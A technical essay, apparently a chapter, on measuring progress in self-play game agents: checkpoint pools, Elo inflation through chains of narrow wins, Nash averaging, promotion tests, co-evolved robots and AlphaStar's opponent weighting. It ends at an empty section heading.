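Ding's badminton pool includes all 30 checkpoints, which he saved every 200,000 training steps, and each version plays 200 rallies against each checkpoint. Near 50%, the measured win rate for a single pairing is accurate to within about seven percentage points, and the average over all 6,000 rallies to within a little over one. The test is therefore least precise for individual pairings, where a forgotten style would show up. Later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, and the exceptions fit his warning about older styles.

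*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) found clearer cycles. When its developers matched non-consecutive networks, they easily found circles of three or more in which each network regularly beat the next. They chose to score networks against a fixed panel, a method they called "panel evaluation", because it was much quicker than a full tournament and correlated well with Elo ratings from one. But both measures average over opponents, so their agreement does not show that the circles are unimportant.

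The choice of training opponents also affected Ding's ratings. For the first three million steps, the learner trained mainly against recent checkpoints, and its rating levelled off towards the end. Ding then compared two ways of continuing, with five independent runs. Learners that kept training against recent opponents stayed near the same level, while those that drew most of their opponents from the whole history of checkpoints kept improving until five or six million steps. Ding suggests that the first group may have overfitted to a narrow style. However, the test pool also consists of checkpoints, so part of the gain may come from practice against similar opponents.

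Opponents that work well for training can make a poor test. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) compared several ways for a language-model agent to pick opponents from a competition pool while improving its game-playing policy. One method that worked well was a ladder, which starts at the opponent ranked 30th and moves up without returning to a weaker one. If a ladder were used to choose test opponents, it would miss forgetting for the same reason that OpenAI's 10-point limit does.

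### Duplicated opponents

Checkpoints saved at regular intervals differ in strategy by uneven amounts. When training slows down, successive checkpoints become nearly identical, but each still counts as a separate opponent in the average win rate.

Suppose a player wins 90% of its games against opponent A and 30% against opponent B, for an average of 60%. If the developers add a copy of A, the average rises to 70%. With nine copies of A and one of B, it is 84%, though the player still wins only 30% of its games against B. Adding copies of B would also lower the average without any change in the player.

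Balduzzi and colleagues show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that copies of an agent can create a ranking where none exists. In their example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 99% of games, so every agent averages 50% against the other two. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 66% and lowers A's to 34%. B then looks like the best of the three only because the opponent it beats appears twice.

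Their remedy, Nash averaging, uses game theory to decide how much each opponent counts. Let $A_{ij}$ be the log-odds that agent $i$ beats agent $j$. Two imaginary players each choose a mixture of agents, and the first player's payoff is the average log-odds of its agents beating the second player's. This is a symmetric zero-sum game. If it has several equilibria, the method takes the one that spreads the weights most evenly. Call those weights $p^*$. The Nash average of agent $i$ is

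$$n_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,p^*_j,$$

its average log-odds of winning against opponents drawn from the equilibrium mixture.

In the three-agent cycle, each agent gets a weight of one third. When the developers duplicate C, the two copies split its third equally, and every agent still has a Nash average of zero. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that exact copies never affect the result. They also proved that if the log-odds follow a single ranking, the best agent gets all the weight, or the best agents share it equally if several tie.

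An old checkpoint that every strong agent beats therefore normally has no weight, but it regains weight if the newest version starts losing to it. Suppose the newest version beats a middle version in 88% of games (log-odds of 2), and the middle version beats an old one in 98% (log-odds of 4). The table compares the case where the newest version still beats the old one with the case where it has lost the ability to.

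| | Newest wins 95% against old | Newest wins 27% against old |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version's average win rate | 92% | 57% |
| Its average with 19 copies of the middle version | 88% | 85% |
| Nash weight of the old version | 0 | 2/7 |
| Nash averages of newest, middle and old | 0, −2, −3 | 0, 0, 0 |

With 19 copies of the middle version in the pool, forgetting lowers the ordinary average by only about three points. The Nash weights change a lot with forgetting, regardless of the number of copies. But the newest version's Nash average is zero in both columns, because no agent in the pool can score above zero against the equilibrium mixture. A developer who plotted only that average would see neither progress nor forgetting. Forgetting shows up instead as the older versions rising to tie with the newest. This tie appears only if the newest version plays the old one, and a limit like OpenAI's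 would prevent that match.

Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only weigh the agents it is given, so it cannot make up for a missing style. They also acknowledge that the weights can jump. In one of their examples, two agents have half the weight each, and an arbitrarily small change in the results moves all of it to one of them. Sampling error could therefore change the weights sharply when developers estimate win rates from a few hundred games. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that when Nash averaging compares agents across tasks, it may judge them on only a few tasks, even when plenty of data is available. Because the method ignores copies, developers also cannot give a common or important case more weight by repeating it.

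Nash averaging applies only to two-player zero-sum games. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the first rating that does not change when copies of a strategy are added, in games with any number of players and any payoffs. They tested it on mixed strategies in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. An ordinary average rated rock highest when the sample of strategies was unbiased, but scissors highest when most of the sample leaned towards paper. The new rating scored every strategy equally in both cases.

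They also simulated a development process that repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter of a small population with random strategies. Both the ordinary average and the new rating brought the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only the new rating did so in a game that was not zero-sum. The simulation therefore gives little reason to expect that developers of two-player zero-sum systems would select better versions with the new rating than with the average.

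*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which redundancy did affect development. Models competed on prompts that tested several skills, and each new model was built to maximize its Elo rating. Over 32 trials, the models steadily specialized in the skills that the initial prompts over-represented. When the simulation used a rating based on equilibrium play, the models kept a broader range of skills. Prompts differ from game opponents, but choosing between versions of a system by their average result against a pool full of similar checkpoints likewise favors versions that specialize in beating those checkpoints.

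Developers can also gain by entering copies of their own system, since the luckiest of several near-identical entrants may rank higher than a single entrant would. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) addresses this on public leaderboards by asking each developer to rank its own models in advance. The leaderboard then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. This method works without identifying which models are copies, but it doesn't address duplicated opponents.

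Checkpoints in a training pool are rarely exact copies, so a guarantee about exact copies is not quite enough. Liu and colleagues designed their method to recognize similar strategies as well as identical ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses the same problem in reward learning, where a language model's developers fit scores to people's choices between pairs of answers. The standard fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies Elo. Adding near-duplicate answers can distort its scores, but a weighted version of the fit avoids this if similar answers have similar chances of being preferred.

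## How beating old versions inflates a rating

Win rates against early checkpoints soon approach 100%, so developers often match each version against recent ones instead and add up the differences to get a rating.

In the Elo system, the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}.$$

In the Elo system, a lead of 200 points corresponds to a win rate of about 76%, and a lead of 400 points to about 91%. Adding the same number to every rating leaves these win rates unchanged, so developers can choose any zero point. The Bradley–Terry model gives each player a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and sets the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ at $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. With $\gamma_i = 10^{r_i/400}$, where $r_i$ is player $i$'s Elo rating, this is the same as the Elo formula.

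Chess federations raise a player's rating after games if the player scored better than the formula predicted, and lower it if the player scored worse. Researchers with a complete set of results can instead fit all the ratings at once, as Bertrand and colleagues do. At the best fit, each player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. So if every pair plays equally often, the ratings put players in the same order as their average win rates.

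Elo also assumes that odds multiply across matchups. If A beats B in 75% of games (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C in 75%, then A must beat C in 90% (9 to 1). Games between A and C can contradict this, but if the two have never played each other, the 90% is purely an assumption.

### A chain of narrow wins

Suppose each new version of a program wins 55% of its games against the version before. Each step is worth

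$$400 \log_{10}\frac{0.55}{0.45} \approx 35 \text{ points},$$

so 100 steps add about 3,500 points. With a lead that large, the newest version should lose to the first about once in 500 million games. The developers never have to play that match to publish the rating.

Suppose B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each in 55% of games. A program that changes from A to B to C and back to A gains about 105 rating points, although it is the same program as at the start. After 33 of these cycles, its rating is about 3,450 points higher, but it still wins exactly half its games against the original.

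No set of ratings can fit all three results, because rating differences around a closed loop must add up to zero. The chain avoids the contradiction by treating the second A as a new player. If the developers also played every other pairing among the four versions, both copies of A would get the same rating.

Chance adds another error. In a match of 400 games without draws, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.5 percentage points, or about 17 Elo points. If the errors at each step are independent, they partly cancel, but the standard error of the total rating gain after 100 steps is still about 170 points. A consistent bias grows much faster. If each version does one percentage point better against its predecessor than its general improvement warrants, this inflates the rating by about 7 points per step, or 700 over 100 steps.

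### Promotion tests

Some developers decide which version of a program to keep by playing the new one against the previous one. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Every 1,000 training steps, the system produced a new checkpoint, which played 400 games against the best version so far. A checkpoint that won more than 55% of them became the new best version, generated the games for further training and served as the opponent in the next test.

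DeepMind set the threshold above 50% to avoid promoting checkpoints on noise alone. A checkpoint exactly as strong as the current best would still pass about 2% of the time. Because only high scores lead to promotion, the scores of promoted checkpoints tend to overstate their strength. A rating that adds up those scores therefore rises too fast, even in a perfectly transitive game.

The test rejects a checkpoint that loses to the current best, but it cannot detect a cycle. In the example above, B, C and A would each pass if their 400-game scores were slightly above their true 55%, because each only has to beat its immediate predecessor. A rating built from successful promotions also can't fall, so its rise is weak evidence of progress.

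Leela Zero, an open-source reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, replaced the fixed 400-game match with a sequential test that stopped as soon as the results were clear enough, sometimes after only dozens of games. The developers promoted a network when the test gave 95% confidence in a 55% win rate over the previous best, which they equate with 35 Elo points. In the Chinese version of their FAQ, they say their Elo figures may be less accurate than DeepMind's, but the test still works for identifying the stronger of two networks.

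AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, dropped the promotion test. It kept one network, updated it continually and always generated training games with the latest version. This avoids the computation needed for test matches, but a version that would lose to its predecessor can stay in training.

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that grew out of Leela Zero's code, also trains without a promotion test. MathAndreas (2018), a follower of the project, complained on its mailing list that its self-play ratings were nearly useless and preferred Leela Zero's, because that project tested networks before promoting them. Promotion tests remove temporary setbacks from the rating curve, but a smoother curve isn't necessarily a more accurate measure of strength against other programs.

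### Self-play ratings and outside opponents

Leela Chess Zero's developers write in the project's FAQ, *Where do I start?*, that self-play tends to exaggerate Elo gains compared with games against other chess engines. They describe the self-play rating as an indicator of the "health" of a training run, not of a network's strength. They also point out that a network could beat every other Leela network head to head and still do worse than some of them against other engines. A complete tournament among the project's own networks would not reveal this.

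The self-play rating could also understate progress. *Lc0 training* (2018), a Leela Chess Zero blog post for volunteers who contributed computing time, compares the self-play rating with two outside measures. One came from games against engines with known ratings, and the other from games against Stockfish 9 with Leela limited to 100 positions per move. Between networks 21600 and 21900, the self-play rating fell a long way while both outside measures rose or stayed flat. The post advises volunteers not to get excited when the self-play curve rises or distressed when it falls.

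The fall in the self-play curve shows that self-play doesn't always inflate ratings. Chance errors in the chain of ratings could have caused it, or the networks could have become worse against related networks without becoming worse against other engines. In either case, a developer who stopped training because of the self-play curve would have ended a run that was holding steady or improving.

In *How strong is leela zero actually?*, a forum user reported seeing the Go program Leela Zero rated 15,000 on its project's website, compared with about 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. The 10,000-point difference does not measure inflation, because the two scales have different zero points. In reply to chut's (2018) question *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, another user explained that Leela Zero's scale starts at random play, while DeepMind tied its scale to a known human level. That user thought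 luck in the matches had also inflated Leela Zero's figures, but gave no measurement.

DeepMind rated the finished AlphaGo Zero in a tournament that included earlier versions of AlphaGo and three older Go programs from outside the company. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, was rated 4,858, which implies that AlphaGo Zero would win about 87% of games between them. In a separate match with longer thinking times, it won 89 of 100. The ratings therefore predicted the result between these two related programs accurately, but the match does not test how well they would predict results against an unrelated program of similar strength.

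In May 2017, David Silver, DeepMind's lead AlphaGo researcher, said that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so he meant that Master could give AlphaGo Lee a three-stone head start. According to Andy Okun, who reported the talk from the summit in Wuzhen, China, Silver warned that handicaps between versions would not necessarily convert directly to handicaps against humans.

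Professional players suggested to Okun that this might be because AlphaGo plays slowly when ahead. An older AlphaGo with a three-stone lead would give its opponent chances to catch up, which a human professional might not do. In the forum thread *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph* (pookpooi, 2017), a member's account of a later press conference offers another explanation, that the newer version may have learned to exploit weaknesses in older versions that humans don't share. The post doesn't make clear whether this example was Silver's own.

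Both explanations are plausible, but neither is backed by a measurement. Master's record against people doesn't settle the matter either. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around the turn of 2017. If its true win rate had been below 95%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of such a streak, so it was probably at least 500 Elo points stronger than those players. But a lead of 1,500 points would fit the streak just as well, so the streak doesn't show how much of Master's 1,119-point lead over AlphaGo Lee would carry over to games against professionals.

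### Exploiting relatives and learning something useful

A self-play rating can rise faster than strength against outsiders for two reasons. The first is that the new version exploits the habits of older ones. Suppose an older version always answers a certain attack badly. A new version that launches this attack in every game will beat the older one more often, but may do no better, or even worse, against an opponent that answers correctly. If the next version fixes this weakness but develops another, the process can repeat, raising the rating each time.

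The second is that the new version has learned something useful that matters more often against its relatives. Suppose it has improved in one type of opening, where it now wins 70% of games against an opponent it used to play evenly. Its older version steers into that opening in 60% of games, but an outside engine does so in only 10%. If all other games remain even, the new version's win rates are

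$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 62\%, \qquad 0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 52\%.$$

This is a gain of 85 Elo points against the older version and 14 against the outside engine. The self-play figure is correct for self-play but six times too large as a forecast of progress against the outside engine, even though there is no cycle and the program has not become worse against any opponent.

Leela Chess Zero's self-play matches did not use an opening book, which is a prepared set of starting moves, but instead used some randomness in the choice of moves, mostly early in the game. In *LCZero*, a discussion of the project's early networks, one participant pointed out that if a network learned which openings to prefer or avoid, its self-play rating would rise, but a test from a fixed opening book would not show the improvement at all. A smaller gain in an outside test can therefore reflect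 the test's starting positions as well as its opponents.

To tell the two causes apart, developers need games that the chain leaves out. They can match the newest version against much older ones, which would reveal a cycle, and against outside programs, both from a fixed book and from the normal starting position. If the newest version gains against everyone but gains most against its relatives, a useful new opening is the more likely cause, and the developer should keep it. If it gains against its recent relatives but declines against outsiders, it more likely just counters the last version, and the developer should not keep promoting versions like it. Adversaries trained to beat the Go program KataGo later showed that even a version that does well in all these games may share a weakness with its whole family.

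Adding outside programs does not guarantee one correct rating either. *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, a chess forum post, reports two sets of games against conventional engines in which Leela's performance ratings differed by 185 points, with a margin of error of 69. Leela's FAQ suggests how this can happen. One network may draw with Stockfish but also draw too often with weaker engines, while another easily beats the weaker engines but loses badly to Stockfish. Which network rates higher then depends on how often each opponent appears in the test.

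Coulom (2021), in *CGOS source on github*, describes what may be a similar effect on a public server where Go programs play for ratings. Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, expected his new version to be stronger than an old one but to get a much lower rating. He suggested that this was because most of an intermediate generation of programs had left the server. Those programs had easily beaten the old program GNU Go and easily lost to newer programs based on neural networks. Without them, the newer programs' ratings depended on playing GNU Go directly. If log-odds added up, as the Elo model assumes, the ratings would be the same either way. Coulom thinks the model is wrong when different kinds of programs play each other.

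### Why one number isn't enough

Non-transitive results also occur outside Go programs. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* cites evidence of them in human chess, the game for which Elo designed his system. In a perfect three-way cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A at the same rate, the best Elo fit predicts an even match for every pairing, however lopsided the real results are.

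Elo can also rank players wrongly when there is no cycle, as average win rates did in Bertrand and colleagues' three-player example. In the general form of that example, player 1 beats each of the others with probability $\gamma$, and player 2 beats player 3 with probability $\delta$, both above one half. If every pair plays equally often, Elo ranks player 2 first whenever

$$(1-\gamma) + \delta > 2\gamma, \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > 3\gamma - 1.$$

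If player 1 wins 55% of its games, player 2 wrongly gets the higher rating as soon as it beats player 3 more than 65% of the time. If player 1 wins 60%, player 2 has to beat player 3 more than 80% of the time. The error is impossible if player 1 wins at least two thirds of its games. The wrong version is therefore most likely to get the top rating when the best candidates are close in strength and one of them is especially good at beating weak opponents. This is common late in training, when successive versions differ little and the pool still contains much weaker checkpoints.

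Bertrand and colleagues propose a rating based on the disc game. Each player's position has two coordinates, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

$$u_i v_j - v_i u_j.$$

If every $v_i$ is 1, this reduces to the difference $u_i - u_j$, which is Elo on another scale. If the $v_i$ are positive but unequal, the expression equals $v_i v_j (u_i/v_i - u_j/v_j)$. The player with the higher ratio $u_i/v_i$ is favoured, and the product $v_i v_j$ scales the margin. Player 1 can therefore have a narrow advantage over players 2 and 3 while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin.

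The smallest convex shape that contains all the players' positions can be used to tell whether they form a cycle. The researchers proved that the game is fully cyclic if the origin lies inside this shape and fully transitive if it lies outside. With three players, the formula can exactly match any win rates strictly between 0% and 100%. Larger groups may need several such pairs of numbers.

In tests on results from real games, the method predicted missing matchups better than Elo. But it cannot recover a cycle from a chain of promotion matches. If each version has played only its neighbours, a steadily rising rating fits the results perfectly without a second number for each version.

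### Beating a frozen self while getting worse

A version can beat its predecessor and still be worse, even in a task with no opponent, where every solution has an objective score. In *Policy-Based Self-Competition for Planning Problems*, Pirnay, Göttl and colleagues (2023) trained a system on two such tasks, finding the shortest tour through a set of cities and scheduling jobs on machines. They turned each task into a contest by giving the learner and an earlier version of it the same problem, and whichever found the better solution won.

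The contest rewards only winning, regardless of the margin. The researchers warn that a system trained this way against its constantly changing self can gradually get worse overall even as it gets better at beating itself. They do not measure how often this happens.

A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a system starts with ten tours of 100 km each. Each new version lengthens a different tour by 20 km and shortens the other nine by 1 km each.

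| Version | Win rate against previous version | Rating from adding up wins | Average tour | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | +382 | 101.1 km | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | +1,908 | 105.5 km | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | +3,817 | 111 km | 0% |

Each version beats the previous one on nine of the ten problems. By the tenth version, small improvements have shortened each tour by a total of 9 km, but one large mistake has lengthened it by 20 km, so every tour is 11 km longer than it was originally. The system now loses to the original on every problem, even though its rating has risen by over 3,800 points.

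Pirnay and colleagues guard against this by freezing the best version so far and using it as the opponent in most training games. Every 400 episodes, they run the current and frozen versions on a fixed set of problems and replace the frozen one only if the current version's total score is higher. In the example, even the first new version would fail this test, because its ten tours are 11 km longer in total. The test resembles AlphaGo Zero's promotion match, but it compares total scores instead of counting wins.

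In experiments on tours of 100 cities, the better of the approach's two variants found routes averaging 3.2% longer than the optimum. The best of three comparison methods averaged 17.7%, even with twice as much search per move. Training a program against a frozen version of itself was therefore compatible with real progress when an independent score decided which version to freeze. Go and chess have no such score for a player's overall strength, so developers have to rely on games against a broader range of opponents.

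## Cycling and forgetting in evolved robots and StarCraft agents

Researchers who evolved competing robots in the 1990s turned to frozen opponents because, like developers today, they had no absolute score for their systems. In competitive co-evolution, two populations such as predators and prey evolve together, and an individual's chance of reproducing depends on how well it does against the other population. Researchers hoped for an arms race, in which every improvement on one side forces an improvement on the other. But, as in self-play, a steady score can mean that both sides are improving or that neither is.

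In 1995, Cliff and Miller, who simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed a test called "current individual versus ancestral opponents", or CIAO. After a run has finished, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponents from every earlier generation. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, describe the result as a triangle of dots, one for each pairing, coloured for a win, so steady progress would fill the triangle with coloured dots.

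Cliff and Miller's pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front of their bodies, and the evaders evolved eyes at the sides or back. But Cliff and Miller described both as specially adapted to their opponents' current strategies, which suggests that they had not become good pursuers and evaders in general.

### Predator and prey robots

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano tested for an arms race in simulations of Khepera, a small wheeled robot. The predator had a camera. The prey could move twice as fast but sensed objects only within three or four centimetres and had blind spots behind it. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps; otherwise, the prey won. Each population had 100 members and evolved for 100 generations. Individuals played the best opponents of the ten previous generations, and the top 20 produced five offspring each.

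To measure progress, the researchers extended CIAO to a "Master Tournament", in which the best individual of each generation plays the best opponents of all 100 generations. In single runs, scores rose for a while and then suddenly dropped. Averaged over ten runs, they did not rise. Even in the best run, whether the predator or the prey came from the later generation made no significant difference to the outcome.

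The reason was a cycle of four strategies:

| Strategy | Beats | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Prey that waits near a wall | The prey often notices the predator too late |
| Prey keeps moving fast | Predator that chases | The prey is twice as fast |
| Predator waits | Prey that keeps moving fast | The prey eventually comes within reach |
| Prey waits near a wall | Predator that waits | Neither approaches, so time runs out |

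In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, gave it up 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generation 58 and again in generation 98. The predators discovered waiting in generation 10, abandoned it after 28 generations, and returned to it in generation 57. Training against ten past generations did not prevent this cycling. The prey went more than 20 generations without fast movement, so by the time they returned to it, the predators' recent training opponents no longer included fast-moving prey.

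Nolfi and Floreano then tried Rosin and Belew's suggested remedy, the "Hall of Fame", which keeps the best individual of every generation as a possible opponent. Each robot played ten opponents drawn at random from all previous generations. Tournament scores rose steadily and came close to the maximum. When the best robots from the two training methods played each other, the Hall of Fame robots did better, but by less than expected from their tournament scores.

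In another experiment, Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view. Tournament scores rose even without the Hall of Fame, and rose further with it. But when robots trained by the two methods competed, those trained without the Hall of Fame tended to win. Results varied widely between runs, and in one of the four comparisons the Hall of Fame robots did better. Even so, the method whose robots did better against their own predecessors did not produce better robots. Nolfi and Floreano suggest that as the archive grows, robots face less and less pressure to beat current opponents.

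The researchers also froze the best robots and evolved new opponents from scratch to beat them. In all the experiments described so far, the new opponents reached perfect or nearly perfect scores within 100 generations. This included the camera experiment, where the robots' tournament scores had risen during training. Robots could therefore improve against 100 generations of opponents and still lose to a single opponent that specialized in beating them.

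Fresh adversaries failed in only one setting, a larger arena with 13 obstacles, where both robots carried lamps and light sensors. In eight of ten cases, predators evolved from scratch caught the frozen prey less than 15% of the time. The prey could be caught, since in nine of ten runs the best co-evolved predators caught the best prey at least 25% of the time. The new predators failed because the first generation almost never caught anything, so there was no basis for selecting the better ones. When an adversary fails, the cause may therefore be its training method rather than the strength of its target.

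Nolfi and Floreano do not think cycling is necessarily a failure. If no strategy beats every other, the best a population can do is switch to whatever beats its current opponents. That argument applies to a population that keeps evolving, but a frozen checkpoint cannot switch, so it needs a strategy, or a mixture of strategies, that does well against all opponents.

### Progress against past opponents and against all opponents

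A distinction from Miconi's *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"* (2009) makes the Hall of Fame result easier to understand. Local progress means doing better against current opponents, historical progress against previous opponents, and global progress against all possible opponents. Miconi argues that researchers often mistake evidence of historical progress for evidence of global progress, and compares this to "using the training set as a test set". He finds the error in standard uses of CIAO and the Master Tournament. His thesis, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), had already drawn the distinction.

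A win rate against a system's own checkpoints measures historical progress, as do the tournament scores of the Hall of Fame robots. Evidence of global progress has to come from opponents with a different history.

Miconi and Channon propose playing the best individuals from separate evolutionary runs against each other. They evolved simulated creatures made of blocks for 500 generations to compete for control of a cube. Within each run, they sampled every tenth generation, which cut the number of games by a factor of 100 while still showing long-term trends. In one run, the first population's champions from around generations 310 and 460 were the only ones in the sample that could beat a group of opponents from around generations 410 to 430. The champions in between had lost that ability, but this loss would have barely changed an average over all opponents.

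*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) also recommends using opponents from independent runs to estimate global progress, and treats performance against opponents from later generations of the same run as a further indication. It compares four training methods for predators and prey, all of which eventually produced global progress, though at different rates. By contrast, Simione and Nolfi (2019) had written that experiments up to then showed no evidence of long-term global progress, and that the most common outcome was a cycle of similar strategies.

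The most successful of the four methods, called Generalist, keeps 80 individuals on each side. Every 20 generations, it picks ten individuals to train against ten opponents, then tests the trained individuals against all 80 opponents. A trained individual enters the population only if it outperforms an existing member. This discards changes that help against the ten training opponents but hurt against the others. Because results against the other 70 opponents affect which individuals survive, those opponents are not strictly held out, and the final test still needs opponents that played no part in training or selection.

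Global progress also doesn't guarantee low exploitability, because the four methods optimize the average score against all possible opponents, not the worst-case score.

### AlphaStar's three test sets

DeepMind faced both forgetting and missing opponents when it built AlphaStar, a system for the two-player video game StarCraft II. Players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. Each plays as one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings. Many strategies beat one another in cycles. DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play, which trains an agent against all its earlier versions, did not produce strong agents.

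In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, described a system called the league. It contains main agents, which try to beat everyone, and exploiters, which look for weaknesses in other agents. The training system regularly saves frozen copies of all of them as further opponents. For testing, the researchers used three sets of frozen opponents:

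| Test set | Opponents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agents | 17 agents trained to follow hand-picked strategies, such as an early attack with cannons or early flying units | Testing main agents against held-out strategies |
| Ablation test agents | The 17 validation agents, plus the first 20 main agents and the first 20 league exploiters for Protoss from full league training | Elo ratings for comparing training methods |
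| Fixed opponents | An equal mixture of the first ten Protoss league exploiters | Comparing learning algorithms |

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see how much it matters. The researchers trained and tested each algorithm against the same fixed opponents, which was reasonable because they wanted to know how well it learned to beat a given opponent. The complete algorithm won 82% of games. A version that couldn't use the opponent's observations to estimate who was winning during training won 22%. This comparison avoids the complications of changing opponents, but it doesn't measure how the agent would do against anyone else.

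### The forgetting that Elo did not show

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing training opponents in a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss players and no exploiters. They measured strength as an Elo rating against the 57 ablation test agents. To measure forgetting, they took the lowest win rate of each version against any past version and averaged it over training. If $w_{t,j}$ is the win rate of version $t$ against an earlier version $j$, and $T$ is the number of versions measured, the result is

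$$m = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \min_{j<t} w_{t,j}.$$

| Training opponents | Elo | Minimum win rate against the past, averaged over time |
|---|---|---|
| Half current self, half prioritized past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| Current self only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Prioritized past versions only | 1,273 | 70% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |

By Elo, plain self-play is only 21 points behind the mixed method, which is the best. A lead that small corresponds to winning at most 53% of games. But plain self-play's minimum win rate against its past versions averaged 46%, so for at least part of training, some past version was beating the current one. A developer who saw only the Elo ratings would have had little reason to choose the mixed method.

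The second column would also be misleading on its own. Fictitious self-play forgot little, but it was rated almost 400 points below plain self-play. An agent that improves slowly can keep beating its earlier versions and still be weak against other opponents.

The minimum win rate tends to fall below the true worst case, because the lowest measurement is often low partly by chance. Suppose an agent has a true win rate of 75% against each of 20 past versions and plays 100 games against each. The lowest of the 20 measured win rates will be around 67% on average. The minimum also depends on how often developers save versions. A version saved moments ago will win about half its games against the current one, so even an agent that forgets nothing will have a minimum near 50%. Minimums are therefore comparable only when the number of versions, their spacing and the number of games are similar.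 Averaging over time can also hide a late collapse among good results from earlier in training.

### Training on the hardest past opponents

AlphaStar's answer to forgetting was prioritized fictitious self-play, which picks past opponents more often if they are hard to beat. If the learner $A$ has a win rate of $w_{A,B}$ against frozen opponent $B$, the chance of picking $B$ is

$$P(B) = \frac{f(w_{A,B})}{\sum_C f(w_{A,C})},$$

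where the sum covers all candidate opponents $C$. The default weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, where a larger $p$ concentrates training on the hardest opponents. An alternative, $f(x) = x(1-x)$, favors opponents close to the learner's own level. It suits weaker learners, which would otherwise spend most of their games losing to opponents far above them.

Suppose the learner beats each of 20 past versions in 95% of games, so that under every rule it plays each of them equally often. It then forgets how to beat one of them, and its win rate against that version falls to 30%. The table compares how the rules respond:

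| Weighting | Share of games against the forgotten version | Average win rate in training games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 5% | 92% |
| $x(1-x)$ | 19% | 83% |
| $1-x$ | 42% | 67% |
| $(1-x)^2$ | 91% | 36% |

With equal weights, the learner plays 19 of every 20 games against versions it already beats easily. The squared rule instead assigns nine games out of ten to the version it has forgotten how to beat, and the weights even out again as the learner's win rate against that version recovers. A drop in the training win rate can therefore mean that the system has detected a weakness and is training the learner to correct it.

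Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as a smooth approximation to maximizing the worst result, whereas equal weighting maximizes the average. They consider the default weighting especially important for strong but rare counter-strategies, which a learner could ignore if it played all past versions equally often.

The rule depends on up-to-date win rates. An opponent that the learner always beats has a weight of zero, so the learner never plays it in training, and if the learner later forgot how to beat it, the forgetting would go unnoticed. AlphaStar avoided this problem by running separate evaluation games throughout training to keep the estimates current. It also reserved 15% of each main agent's games for past main agents that the agent could no longer beat and for past exploiters of the main agents. If there were no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters, these games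 went to self-play. Another 50% were prioritized games against the whole league, and the remaining 35% were self-play.

In the ablation, however, prioritizing opponents hardly changed the measure of forgetting, which was 69% with equal weights and 70% with prioritized ones. It did raise the rating by 130 points, presumably because the learner wasted fewer games. Adding self-play raised the rating by another 267 points without increasing forgetting. The main protection against forgetting in these experiments came from playing old versions, regardless of how they were weighted.

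How a method weights old versions can still matter in a more cyclic game. In rock-paper-scissors experiments, Hernandez and colleagues tried a rule that draws opponents from the whole history but weights each version by one over the square of its age. In a long history, the ten most recent versions get about 94% of the games. This learner cycled, as the plain self-play learner did, although every old version remained available. AlphaStar's rule gives an old version more weight whenever it starts beating the learner, regardless of its age.

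Hernandez and colleagues also tested policy-space response oracles, a relative of the double oracle method that trains each new version against an equilibrium mixture of earlier ones. Its results at first looked like steady progress, but checkpoints after the 37th lost to checkpoints 20 to 26, and the losses grew as training continued. Of the 100 checkpoints, the 34th had the largest weight in the equilibrium mixture. This does not prove the next 66 were weaker, because the weights depend heavily on which checkpoints are included. When only the first 92 were included, the 92nd had the largest weight, at about 3%, and adding the final eight reduced this to about 1%.

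The method adds a new version only after it reaches a set win rate against the current mixture. In the main experiment, this was 72% over 50 games. When the researchers required 80% over 45 games, no new version qualified. They suggest that the initial network plays more or less at random, which in this game is an equilibrium strategy, so no learner can reliably beat it.

### Adding exploiters to the league

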